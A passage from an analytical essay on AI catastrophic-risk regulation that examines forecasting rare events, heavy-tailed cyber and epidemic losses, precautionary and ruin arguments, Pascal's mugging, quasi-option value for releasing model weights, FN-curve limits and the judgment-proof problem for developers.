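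A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is only weak evidence that their estimates for rare catastrophes are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, but the other never goes below 1 percent, and so overstates the probability of a one-in-a-million event ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

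They also have a political objection. A government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the release of downloadable models, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and a guess is not enough. They still support forecasts of milestones such as test scores and economic effects, because people can check those within a few years, and they favour policies that do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

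The argument is strongest for extinction and weakens as the severity threshold falls. Billion-dollar cyberattacks have happened several times, so an analyst can start from real cases and estimate how AI would change their frequency. Epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths have also happened, though deliberate ones on that scale have not. Forecasts of biological attacks therefore fall between those of extinction and cyberattacks, with some evidence about how diseases spread and almost none about how many people would try to start an epidemic.

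*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends the use of probabilities for rare and unique events. Hickman worked at Metaculus, a forecasting website, and disclosed this in her reply. She argues that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress well, and complement tools such as scenario planning. The virology forecast is a good example of this accountability, since the experts' answers were precise enough for anyone to see that they were wrong. But her argument only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, who already accept forecasts of progress, because someone who correctly predicts a test score may still be very wrong about the chance of an epidemic.

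Another reply, from a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that uncertainty applies to low estimates as well as high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to see how anyone can be so sure what would raise it. The reader suggests that governments should also ask whether their policies would help if the risk were high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom, which is a reasonable legal principle but doesn't reduce the danger.

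A rough probability can still be useful when a decision does not depend on its exact value. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would halve the chance of an event that costs $50 billion. On expected cost alone, it is worth buying if the yearly chance of the event is above 0.04 percent. Two experts who put that chance at 0.3 and 3 percent disagree by a factor of ten, but the safeguard is worth buying on either estimate. Suppose instead that halving the chance required withholding a model from the public, at a cost of $5 billion a year. The yearly chance would then have to be above 20 percent, so neither estimate would justify the measure on expected cost alone.

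## The case from expected harm, heavy tails and repeated exposure

Rough probabilities are enough for a first comparison of a possible catastrophe with a harm that people can already count. Suppose that fraud with language models costs a country $1 billion every year, and that an AI-assisted attack that would cost $200 billion has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The expected harm of the attack is $2 billion a year ($200 billion × 0.01), twice that of the fraud. A government that cares only about average harm should worry more about the attack.

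Where the government should spend its money also depends on how much harm the spending would prevent. If $50 million a year would prevent a tenth of the fraud, it would save $100 million. Spending the same amount on security would save $200 million if it lowered the yearly chance of the attack from 1 to 0.9 percent, but only $40 million if it lowered the chance to 0.98 percent.

Comparing expected harm puts the attack first because its expected harm is larger, but that is no reason to put it in a separate category. If the fraud cost $3 billion a year, it would come first instead. Published estimates show how easily the order can change. Anterola and colleagues attribute about $50 billion a year of added harm to low-skill cybercrime. Forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts implied at least 1,200 extra deaths a year from epidemics if AI matched a top team of virologists. At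 the $13 million that American transport regulators would spend to prevent one death, that is about $16 billion, so the cybercrime seems worse. But the figure of 1,200 is based on each epidemic killing only 100,000 people. With Righetti's average toll of about 1.4 million, the same probabilities give 16,800 deaths a year, or about $218 billion. Both sets of estimates are weak, and the ranking depends mostly on how bad the worst events are.

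### When a few events cause most of the harm

Many kinds of loss have a *heavy tail*, which means that extreme events are common enough to make up much of the total. The simplest description of such losses is the Pareto distribution. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, define it with two numbers: θ, the smallest loss that counts, and α, the tail exponent. The chance that a loss is greater than *x* is

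(θ/*x*)<sup>α</sup>, for any *x* of at least θ.

A smaller α means a heavier tail. When α is above 1, the mean loss is αθ/(α − 1), and the worst fraction *q* of events accounts for a share *q*<sup>1 − 1/α</sup> of all losses. For the worst 1 percent of events, that share is about 5 percent when α is 3 and about 46 percent when α is 1.2.

| Tail exponent α | How much rarer are losses ten times as large? | Mean loss, as a multiple of the smallest | Share of losses from the worst 1 percent of events |
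|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 times | 1.5 | 5% |
| 1.2 | 16 times | 6 | 46% |
| 0.74 | 5.5 times | Infinite | Approaches 100% as the record grows |

The mean is infinite whenever α is 1 or less. Suppose α is 0.74 and losses are grouped into bands of $1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million and so on. Each band has 5.5 times fewer events than the one below it, but its events are ten times as large, so it adds 1.8 times as much to the expected loss. The total grows without limit as higher bands are added.

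No real loss can be infinite, because the amount of money in the world is finite. Chen and Wang still defend infinite-mean models because they often fit the data better. An analyst can make the mean finite by capping the losses, but the mean then depends heavily on the cap. With an α of 0.7 and a smallest loss of $1 million, counting every loss above $100 billion as $100 billion gives a mean of about $103 million. Raising the cap to $1 trillion doubles the mean to about $208 million. The median is $2.7 million either way, and a record of a few hundred events would probably contain nothing near either cap. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can be sure that a real dataset comes from a distribution with an infinite mean.

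Past averages can mislead even when the mean is finite. A record of 50 events has a 61 percent chance (0.99<sup>50</sup>) of containing none of the worst 1 percent of events, and nothing in the record will show that they are missing. The average loss in a record without them will typically be only a little over half the true mean if α is 1.2, compared with about 96 percent if α is 3. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) therefore advises against single-figure forecasts for heavy-tailed quantities and recommends studying the extremes.

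Heavy tails are a better reason for separate treatment than expected harm, because they change which methods work. An insurer can normally make its losses more predictable by selling more policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, points out that this fails when one loss can be larger than all the others together. Each new policy then adds more exposure to a catastrophe than premiums to pay for one. Even with a less extreme tail, an insurer needs much larger reserves for a rare, huge loss than for many small ones with the same expected cost.

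### How heavy is the tail of cyber losses?

The IMF puts most direct reported losses from cyberattacks at around $0.5 million but warns of a growing risk of losses of $2.5 billion or more. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, studied a commercial database of more than 132,000 cyber events from 2008 to 2020. For malicious data breaches, the mean loss was $24.9 million and the median was $0.5 million. Their estimates of the tail index α were mostly below 0.5, and they concluded that cyber losses are generally "of the infinite mean type". Chen and Wang cite two other studies that put α between 0.6 and 0.7.

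These results have a serious weakness. Malavasi and colleagues could use only 3,792 of the events, fewer than 3 percent, because the others lacked information on the loss or the company. Companies often keep cyberattacks quiet, and large losses are probably harder to hide than small ones, so the tail in the data could be heavier than the real one.

A catastrophe also usually involves many victims at once. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) looked for such events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. They used a language model to find claims that shared a cause, and identified more than 150 events with at least two victims. Claims data don't show the full economic loss, so they ranked the events by number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims available from each year. A Pareto distribution with an α of 0.74 fitted the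 adjusted counts well. Two distributions with thinner tails fitted slightly better on average, but the difference was too small to rule out any of the three.

Henderson and colleagues then estimated how often to expect an event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data. Their average estimate was once every 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years across 10,000 resamplings of the data. They assumed that the biggest event cost $2 billion, so one 100 times as large would cost about $200 billion. If every such event cost $200 billion, the expected harm would be just under $1 billion a year, about the same as the certain loss from fraud in the example above.

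The estimate is probably too reassuring, for three reasons. First, it averages the times between events instead of the yearly chances. If one fit gives 50 years between events and another gives 362, the average is 206 years, but the yearly chances are 2 percent and 0.28 percent, which average 1.1 percent, or one event every 88 years. Second, the $2 billion figure looks low. Parametrix put the direct losses from the CrowdStrike outage at $5.4 billion for large American companies alone, and scaling from that figure would give $540 billion instead of $200 billion. Third, the method predicts an event ten times as large as the biggest one only every 28 years, but a longer record contains nine such events since 1998 if the biggest one cost $1 billion. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82 percent of the losses in that record came between 1998 and 2004.

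They also give reasons why the true tail could be thinner than a Pareto distribution implies. People respond to disasters as they happen. During NotPetya, companies that the malware had not yet reached switched off their computers. Even a $200 billion loss would not be unprecedented for insurers, since two natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more.

Almost all these data come from before AI agents could carry out whole attacks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds signs that AI incidents are becoming less frequent relative to use while the largest losses are growing. The Tribune's *IMF warns AI-driven cyber threats could destabilize global financial markets* reports the IMF's concern that AI makes simultaneous attacks on widely used systems more likely. If so, the past record could understate the risk of extreme losses, but nobody has yet measured such a change in the distribution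 of losses.

Heavy tails also make it harder to defend any particular severity threshold. Henderson and colleagues assume that events above and below $1 billion come from the same distribution. If so, a law that uses that figure is dividing a continuous range at a convenient point, not a natural boundary.

### The deadliest epidemics

The best-known claim that death tolls have an infinite mean comes from *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020), which uses data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The mean toll was 4.9 million and the median 76,000. For epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, Cirillo and Taleb estimated a tail exponent α of about 0.6, which implies an infinite mean.

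An epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb used a method that accounts for this limit. It gave a mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. They conclude that simple averages understate the danger, and that it is a mistake to compare pandemic deaths with deaths from falls or car accidents, which vary much less from year to year.

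Their estimate of α is very uncertain. They put its inverse at 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, so a value below 1, which would make the mean finite, is well within the normal range of error. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same data and found that a *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve, fitted them equally well. The tail of a log-normal distribution eventually becomes thinner than any Pareto tail, so its mean is always finite. Corral also showed how incomplete the record is, with only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years since 2000.

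The disagreement makes less practical difference than it seems to, because the historical average is probably too low an estimate of the danger whichever curve is right. Even with deaths capped at the world's population, Corral's fitted log-normal curve implies a mean of about 14 million deaths per epidemic, nearly three times the average in the record.

The historical record consists of natural epidemics, most of which occurred before modern medicine. A designed pathogen might spread more easily than natural ones, or it might barely spread at all if the group that made it had little skill.

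### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that heavy tails could make ordinary cost-benefit analysis impossible. His example was global warming, but the reasoning is general. Researchers who have never seen a catastrophe have to estimate from limited data how widely outcomes can vary. When they allow for the uncertainty in that estimate, very bad outcomes become more likely than any single estimate would suggest. More data reduce this effect but never remove it.

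Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that losing a dollar hurts people more the poorer they are. In one standard version, welfare losses quadruple each time people's consumption halves. If each further halving is half as likely as the one before, it adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total is infinite. If each is only a tenth as likely, it adds 0.4 times as much, and the total is finite. Under Weitzman's assumptions, damage rises faster than probability falls, so a society should be willing to give up almost everything to avoid even a small risk. This result is called the *dismal theorem*.

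Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of distribution matters a great deal, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which a wide range of uncertain situations do not meet. The probabilities of increasingly extreme outcomes must fall slowly enough, and people's welfare losses must grow without limit as their consumption approaches zero. If the loss has an upper limit, however large, the expected loss is finite and an analyst can compare it with the cost of prevention.

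Nordhaus's reply is a convincing objection to treating the infinity as real, but the practical problem remains. The answer may still depend on an upper limit that nobody can measure, just as the mean cyber loss doubled when the cap rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to its technical details. Those ideas are easier to defend than the theorem because they only require analysts to take the worst outcomes seriously and say which distribution they have assumed.

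The theorem has little relevance to most of the failures that laws such as SB 53 cover, because a billion-dollar cyberattack or a weapon that kills 100 people would not bring a whole society's consumption close to zero. It matters only for the most extreme outcomes, such as a pandemic that destroys civilisation or a permanent loss of control that ends in human extinction.

### Small risks that people take again and again

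A risk that seems small in one year can become large over a lifetime. If there is a 1 percent chance each year of a loss from which nobody can recover, the chance that it happens within 50 years is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39 percent. Over 200 years, it is 87 percent. Risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. If companies release 20 models a year and each carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of such a loss, each release looks safe, but the chance of a loss within 50 years is about 10 percent.

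Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, base a strict rule on the danger of repeated exposure to ruinous risks. They compare society to a gambler who can't return to the game after losing everything. However small the chance of ruin in each round, a gambler who keeps playing will eventually be ruined. They also argue that the harm from ruin is infinite because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can justify any real chance of it. When an action might cause ruin on a global scale, they want its supporters to show with near certainty that it is safe. For smaller or more local harms, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

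One reply is that the arithmetic assumes a constant risk. Suppose the yearly chance of ruin starts at 1 percent but falls by a tenth each year as people improve their safeguards. The total chance then never rises above about 10 percent. If the yearly chance instead grows by a twentieth each year, the total reaches almost 90 percent within 50 years. Either is possible for advanced AI, because models are gaining dangerous abilities while developers and governments are learning how to control them. The ruin argument is therefore a strong reason to bring the yearly risk down quickly, but it doesn't show that ruin is inevitable.

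People may also be unsure what the risk is. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent has an average estimate of 1 percent for the first year. But their estimated chance of ruin within 50 years is about 32 percent, compared with 39 percent for someone who knows the yearly risk is 1 percent. If 50 years pass safely, they should also lower their confidence in the 2 percent figure from 50 percent to about 27 percent. A long safe period is therefore some evidence of safety, although Taleb and colleagues are right that it can't prove there is no danger, since nobody is left to record a ruin.

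The second reply is that societies recover from most catastrophes, as they did from NotPetya and COVID-19, though many of the people affected did not. If the yearly chance of a recoverable attack stays the same, so does the expected harm per year, even though the chance of at least one attack grows over time. Repeated exposure adds to the expected-harm argument only when the first loss makes recovery impossible, as with extinction or a permanent loss of control. The ruin argument therefore supports a separate category far narrower than California's.

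Treating ruin as infinitely bad also makes it hard to choose between two dangerous options. If one policy has a 1 percent chance of ruin and another has a 10 percent chance, both have infinite expected harm, although the first is better. This matters because restricting AI could have dangers of its own, for example if it delayed a vaccine against a natural pandemic. A rule of minimising the chance of ruin would avoid the problem without assuming that the harm is infinite.

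Taleb and colleagues accept that some risks are practically zero, such as those from natural changes that life on Earth has survived for billions of years. They also call for severe limits on genetically modified organisms but consider the possible harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited. Much of the difficulty in applying their rule is therefore in deciding which dangers could really be global and final, and the rule helps less with that decision than one might expect from how strict it is.

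### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

If a large enough harm can outweigh any small probability, far-fetched dangers could control every decision. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* illustrates the problem. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but however small a probability he gives the promise, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to make the expected value favourable. A person who always follows expected value seems bound to hand over the wallet. The same reasoning applies to threats, so someone could demand control of AI policy by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome.

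One solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000 because he took that to be a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, and such men do not worry about it. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), also defends a threshold, partly because people live only once. He argues that someone who keeps taking bets with tiny chances of huge rewards will almost certainly die having lost a great deal and won nothing. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

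*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) accepts that letting tiny probabilities of vast benefits guide choices seems fanatical, but argues that refusing to do so is worse. Most people would give up the certainty of saving some people for a 99 percent chance of saving a thousand times as many. A second exchange, which lowers the probability by another 1 percent of its value and multiplies the number of people by another thousand, still looks attractive. After 1,000 such exchanges, the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 23,000. A person who rejects that final gamble must either refuse one of the attractive exchanges or give up the principle that a series of improvements leads to something better. Wilkinson also argues that people who avoid fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on events they cannot affect, even events in ancient Egypt.

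Thresholds also create a practical problem for regulators. Suppose a regulator ignores any risk of catastrophe below 1 in a million. A thousand model releases, each with a 1 in 2 million chance of causing a catastrophe, would all pass, although together they carry a chance of about 1 in 2,000. A sensible threshold would have to apply to the whole programme of releases, and it would still treat a probability just above the line very differently from one just below it. But Wilkinson's arguments don't make it easier to accept that Pascal should hand over his wallet in the Pascal's mugging thought experiment. Philosophers have not found a rule that avoids all of these results.

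A regulator doesn't need to settle the dispute to deal with most AI risks, because the estimated probabilities are not tiny. The biosecurity experts' added epidemic risk of 1.2 percent a year, the yearly chance of an extra major cyberattack implied by Anterola and colleagues' inputs, and the 2022 tournament's median estimates of extinction from AI are all above 0.2 percent, which is 20 times Buffon's threshold and trillions of times Monton's. People routinely insure against house fires, which are less likely in a given year than the experts' 1.2 percent.

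These estimates could be far too high, as Narayanan and Kapoor warn about estimates of extinction risk. But doubt about an estimate doesn't by itself make the probability tiny. Someone who is 90 percent sure that the yearly risk is essentially zero, and otherwise thinks it is 1 percent, should act on a yearly risk of 0.1 percent. The Pascal's mugging objection would apply only if they were almost completely certain that the danger isn't real.

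The effect of one decision can be much smaller than the total risk. If a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a $50 billion attack by 1 in 10 million, it prevents $5,000 of expected harm a year, and a regulator can reasonably reject it if it costs more than that, without any special rule about tiny probabilities. Counting everyone who might live in the distant future changes the result. If extinction would prevent 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, lowering its probability by 1 in a trillion is worth 10,000 lives in expectation, and almost any safeguard would seem justified. The same reduction is worth 0.008 lives if the regulator counts only the 8 billion people alive today.

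## The case from irreversibility, mass loss and unpaid damage

Two losses of the same size and probability have the same expected harm, even if people can repair only one of them. Expected harm is also the same for 100 deaths in one explosion as for 100 separate deaths, and it leaves out who pays for the damage. Each of these omissions has led some economists, lawyers or philosophers to argue that an ordinary cost-benefit calculation is not enough for catastrophes.

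### Waiting when a mistake is permanent

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher studied the choice between developing a piece of land and leaving it wild. Development is permanent, but wild land can still be developed later, so if people might learn more about the wild land's value in the meantime, they have an extra reason to wait. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. This benefit of waiting is called *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

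Releasing a model's weights is a similar choice, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Suppose a release would bring $1 billion in benefits in the first year and $9 billion after that. There is a 10 percent chance that the model has a dangerous ability, in which case the release will eventually cause $80 billion in damage. The expected damage is $8 billion, so releasing the model now is worth $2 billion on average. An analyst who compared that only with never releasing the model would recommend release.

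The developer could instead spend the first year on tests that show for certain whether the model has the ability. It would give up the first $1 billion, but it would have a 90 percent chance of finding the model safe and gaining the other $9 billion, and a 10 percent chance of keeping a dangerous model private and gaining nothing. Testing first is therefore worth $8.1 billion, about four times as much as releasing the model at once. A year's delay without tests would be worth only $1 billion (9 − 8), less than an immediate release. The $7.1 billion difference between delaying with tests and delaying without them is the quasi-option value.

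Even if the tests missed half of all dangerous models, waiting would still be worth about $4.6 billion. But the case for waiting depends on the release being permanent. If the model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can withdraw it when something goes wrong. Suppose a dangerous model would do $2 billion of damage in the first year before the developer noticed and switched it off. Releasing at once would then be worth $8.9 billion, more than waiting.

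The argument also depends on how the developer learns. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. If a developer can learn about a model's dangers only from public use, it learns nothing from a year in the laboratory, and in the example it should release the model now. Language models involve both kinds of learning. A developer can run a laboratory trial with novices while a model is still private, but no test can show how many people would try to misuse it. The argument therefore favours a limited or reversible release in many cases, because the developer can learn from some real use and still change its mind.

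In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein turns this reasoning into a rule for governments, which he calls the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When regulators face an irreversible loss and don't know how large or likely it is, they should be willing to pay extra to keep their options open. His main example is climate change, where he contrasts "act, then learn" with "wait and learn". These labels are confusing when applied to a model's release, because there the precaution is to wait.

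Sunstein also warns that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. If a government delays an oil project for five years, the use of that oil during those years is lost for good. Delaying a model can do more harm, for instance if it would have helped doctors treat patients who die in the meantime. In the example, immediate release is the better choice only if the first year's benefits exceed $7.1 billion. A regulator who ignored those benefits would misuse the argument by always choosing to wait. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes the extra cost as a premium, which can be too high.

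Sunstein's second conception of irreversibility is that some losses, such as the disappearance of a species, are different in kind from a loss of money, so no payment can replace them. It doesn't depend on waiting for information. Sunstein says these losses aren't infinitely valuable, and he thinks the conception suggests a way of thinking about them but no particular policy. It is therefore a weak basis for a legal category, though it explains why many people find it strange to list a billion-dollar outage and the deaths of 50 people as alternatives in the same definition.

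### Human extinction

Extinction is the most extreme case of irreversible loss, because nobody would be left to use information that arrived afterwards. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would say the opposite. He reasoned that civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and that if the survivors rebuilt it, those years might be a tiny fraction of its whole history.

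With 8 billion people alive, the second war kills 80 million more than the first. That is about 1 percent of its toll, so Parfit's conclusion depends almost entirely on people who do not yet exist. Someone who thinks that never being born harms nobody can reject it. They could still think extinction worse than its death toll suggests, because it would also end projects that living people care about, but not by nearly as much as Parfit claims.

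Nick Bostrom quantified Parfit's idea in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). His figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives assumes that a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years and that each lives for a century. With that many lives at stake, even tiny reductions in risk seem worth almost any sacrifice. As a rule of thumb, Bostrom recommends that people who want to do good maximise the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe.

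The philosopher David Thorstad objects that calculations like this assume a safe future. If other dangers give humanity a 0.1 percent chance of extinction every year, indefinitely, it can expect to last about another 1,000 years. Surviving this year's danger would then save about 10<sup>10</sup> lives on Bostrom's other assumptions, a millionth of his figure. People who think extinction is likely, and will stay likely, therefore have less reason to think preventing it is overwhelmingly valuable. To get the larger figure, they must also believe that the risk will fall to almost nothing once humanity gets through a dangerous period.

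Bostrom has another argument that relies less on enormous numbers. People are very uncertain about what is ultimately valuable, and later generations may understand it better. Keeping humanity alive and able to choose its course therefore has a large option value, even for someone who can't say what the future should contain. This is Arrow and Fisher's argument applied to humanity's whole future. It also covers a permanent loss of control, even one that kills nobody at first. Irreversibility therefore supports a separate category for extinction and permanent loss of control, though that category is as narrow as the one the ruin argument supports.

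### Are 100 deaths at once worse than 100 separate deaths?

Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk*, imagines 1,000 people who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying this year. In one version, the deaths are independent, like heart failure among people with high cholesterol. In the other, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single disaster kills everyone, and otherwise nobody dies. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. If a government can afford to remove only one of these risks, should it choose the second?

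A simple economic analysis gives no reason to value preventing a single disaster more than preventing separate accidents that pose the same risk to each person. If 1,000 people would each pay $13,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, removing either risk is worth $13 million. Linnerooth-Buyer points out that this assumes people care only about their own odds of survival, and that friends and relatives would pay nothing. However, accounting for grief doesn't clearly justify giving the disaster more weight. She cites a remark by the economist Richard Zeckhauser that there may be less suffering from bereavement when whole families die together.

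Safety engineers have had to answer the question in practice when deciding how often a chemical plant or a railway may have an accident of a given size. They plot the frequency of accidents that kill at least *N* people against *N*, usually with each axis marked in powers of ten. This *FN-curve* is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with deaths as the measure of damage. A regulator then draws a limit line on the same graph, and an installation fails if its curve rises above that line at any point.

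Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out one well-known limit in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure is based on ministers' judgment that industrial installations on Canvey Island, on the Thames, posed a just tolerable risk to people nearby after improvements to the site. HSE applies the limit directly only to major industrial installations, and warns that it may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

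This limit is a single point, so a regulator needs a slope to extend it to larger accidents. *Safety Standards*, a teaching text from TU Delft in the Netherlands, gives the limit as *C*/*N*<sup>α</sup>, where *N* is the number of deaths, *C* sets the height of the line and α sets its steepness. When α is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare, which engineers call risk-neutral. When α is 2, it must be 100 times as rare, which they call risk-averse. The table extends the British point with both slopes.

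| Deaths in one accident | Neutral line (slope −1): at most once in | Risk-averse line (slope −2): at most once in |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 5,000 years | 5,000 years |
| 500 or more | 50,000 years | 500,000 years |
| 5,000 or more | 500,000 years | 50 million years |

If an installation's curve followed the neutral line, accidents that kill 500 to 5,000 people would cause as many expected deaths as those that kill 50 to 500. On the risk-averse line, the larger accidents would cause a tenth as many expected deaths as the smaller ones. At 5,000 deaths the two limits differ by a factor of 100, so the choice of slope can matter more than the starting point.

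*Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the British regulator HSE has since withdrawn, told inspectors how to judge safety at major chemical sites. It used the neutral slope and said that recent research had questioned the use of an explicit mathematical aversion to large accidents. Inspectors were to rely mainly on the expected number of deaths, which comes close to treating 100 deaths in one accident the same as 100 deaths in separate accidents.

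### Three objections to counting large accidents extra

Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that an aversion to catastrophes conflicts with a wish to share risk fairly. Suppose one person will certainly die unless a second person shares the danger, which would give each an independent 50 percent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one either way. Sharing is fairer, but it creates a 25 percent chance that both die and a 25 percent chance that neither does. Someone who thinks that two deaths together are more than twice as bad as one should therefore let one person bear the whole risk.

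Because of this conflict, a regulator who gives extra weight to mass deaths could lower the chance of a very large toll by concentrating a danger on a small group. Most people would find that repugnant. But a survey reported in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982) suggested that, given such choices, a majority preferred avoiding catastrophe to spreading the risk. They may not have noticed the unfairness, or may have minded it less than Keeney expected.

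Linnerooth-Buyer replies that Keeney's proof holds only if the number of deaths is all that matters. People may also care how the odds come about. A driver has some control over the risk of a crash, while someone who lives near a chemical plant has almost none over the risk of a leak. She thinks this dislike of collective risks, although it breaks the standard rules of expected utility, is easier to defend than a belief that lives count for more when people lose them together. Keeney later widened his approach in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), where he and Robert Winkler separated the fairness of the process that exposes people to risk from the fairness of who dies.

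Lack of control doesn't separate catastrophes from diffuse harms very well, though. The victims of a released pathogen didn't choose the risk, but neither did a job applicant rejected by an unfair hiring model. If control is what matters, a regulator should give extra weight to all harms that people can't avoid, including small ones.

*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984) argues against giving extra weight to deaths that occur in a single accident. Many analysts had proposed that the social cost of *N* deaths in one accident grows with *N*<sup>α</sup>, with α above 1. If α is 2, one accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 10,000 separate deaths. Slovic and his colleagues reviewed several empirical studies and found too little justification for any formula based on the number of deaths alone, partly because people treat an accident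 as a signal of future trouble. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, yet it changed the American nuclear industry because it suggested that worse accidents were possible.

An event that kills many people can also cause further harm. If the injured fill a city's hospitals, for instance, patients with unrelated illnesses may die too. Analysts can estimate those additional deaths directly, which is better than multiplying the initial death toll by an arbitrary factor. The same is true of fear and political upheaval, which depend on an accident's cause and who seems to be at fault, as well as on its size.

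The third objection, made by Evans and Verlander (1997) in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk*, is that limit lines can give unreasonable and inconsistent verdicts. The verdicts can be unreasonable because only the worst point on a curve matters. For example, suppose the limit is 1/*N* accidents a year, which is far too lax for real use but makes the arithmetic easy. A plant whose only possible accident kills 100 people, with a frequency of 0.011 a year, fails with 1.1 expected deaths a year. A plant whose curve lies exactly on the line up to 1,000 deaths passes with about 7.5 expected deaths a year.

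Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example of the inconsistency. One system has 0.1 accidents a year that each kill 10 people, and another has 0.01 a year that each kill 100. Each is exactly at the limit of 1/*N*. If a regulator judges them together, the limit should double, and the pair should be exactly at it. Instead, the pair reaches only 55 percent of the limit, because the two systems come closest to the line at different accident sizes. The verdict therefore depends on whether the regulator treats them as one system or two. A developer with several models could raise the same problem by asking for them to be assessed together.

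Evans and Verlander would replace the lines with a rule to minimise average harm, under which a regulator could still treat some harms as worse than others. A regulator who gave extra weight to mass deaths would be making an explicit value judgment that others could challenge. That weight would apply to accidents of every size, with no special class starting at 50 deaths.

### Damage that a developer cannot pay for

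A company may also have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe if it could not pay for the damage. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes will normally buy any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents. But no company can pay more than it owns, and limited liability usually protects its shareholders from paying the rest. The economist Steven Shavell called this the *judgment-proof problem* in a 1986 paper and showed that companies that cannot pay in full take too little care and engage in too much risky activity. They also have less reason to buy insurance, since it would partly cover harm they could not have paid for anyway.

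If a developer with $10 billion in assets has a model with a 1 percent yearly chance of causing $200 billion in damage, the expected harm is $2 billion a year. The developer's own expected loss is only $100 million a year, because it can't lose more than its assets. A safeguard that halves the chance reduces the expected harm by $1 billion a year but the developer's expected loss by only $50 million. The developer will therefore reject the safeguard if it costs $60 million a year, even though it would save everyone else an expected $950 million.

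If the same model caused $2 billion of damage every year through many small incidents, and the developer had to pay for all of it, the developer would have a strong reason to halve the damage, because doing so would save it $1 billion a year. The expected harm is the same as in the single-event case, where the shortfall arises only because the damage comes all at once.

Diffuse harms also often go unpaid, because few victims of a $1,000 fraud will sue and fewer could show that a model contributed. A developer who escapes 95 percent of claims has as little reason to be careful as one who can pay only 5 percent of a disaster. But a court can make up for the claims that are never brought or that fail by charging the developer 20 times the damage in each case that succeeds. Higher damages would not give a company with $10 billion more reason to prevent a $200 billion disaster, because it already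 could not pay the full bill.

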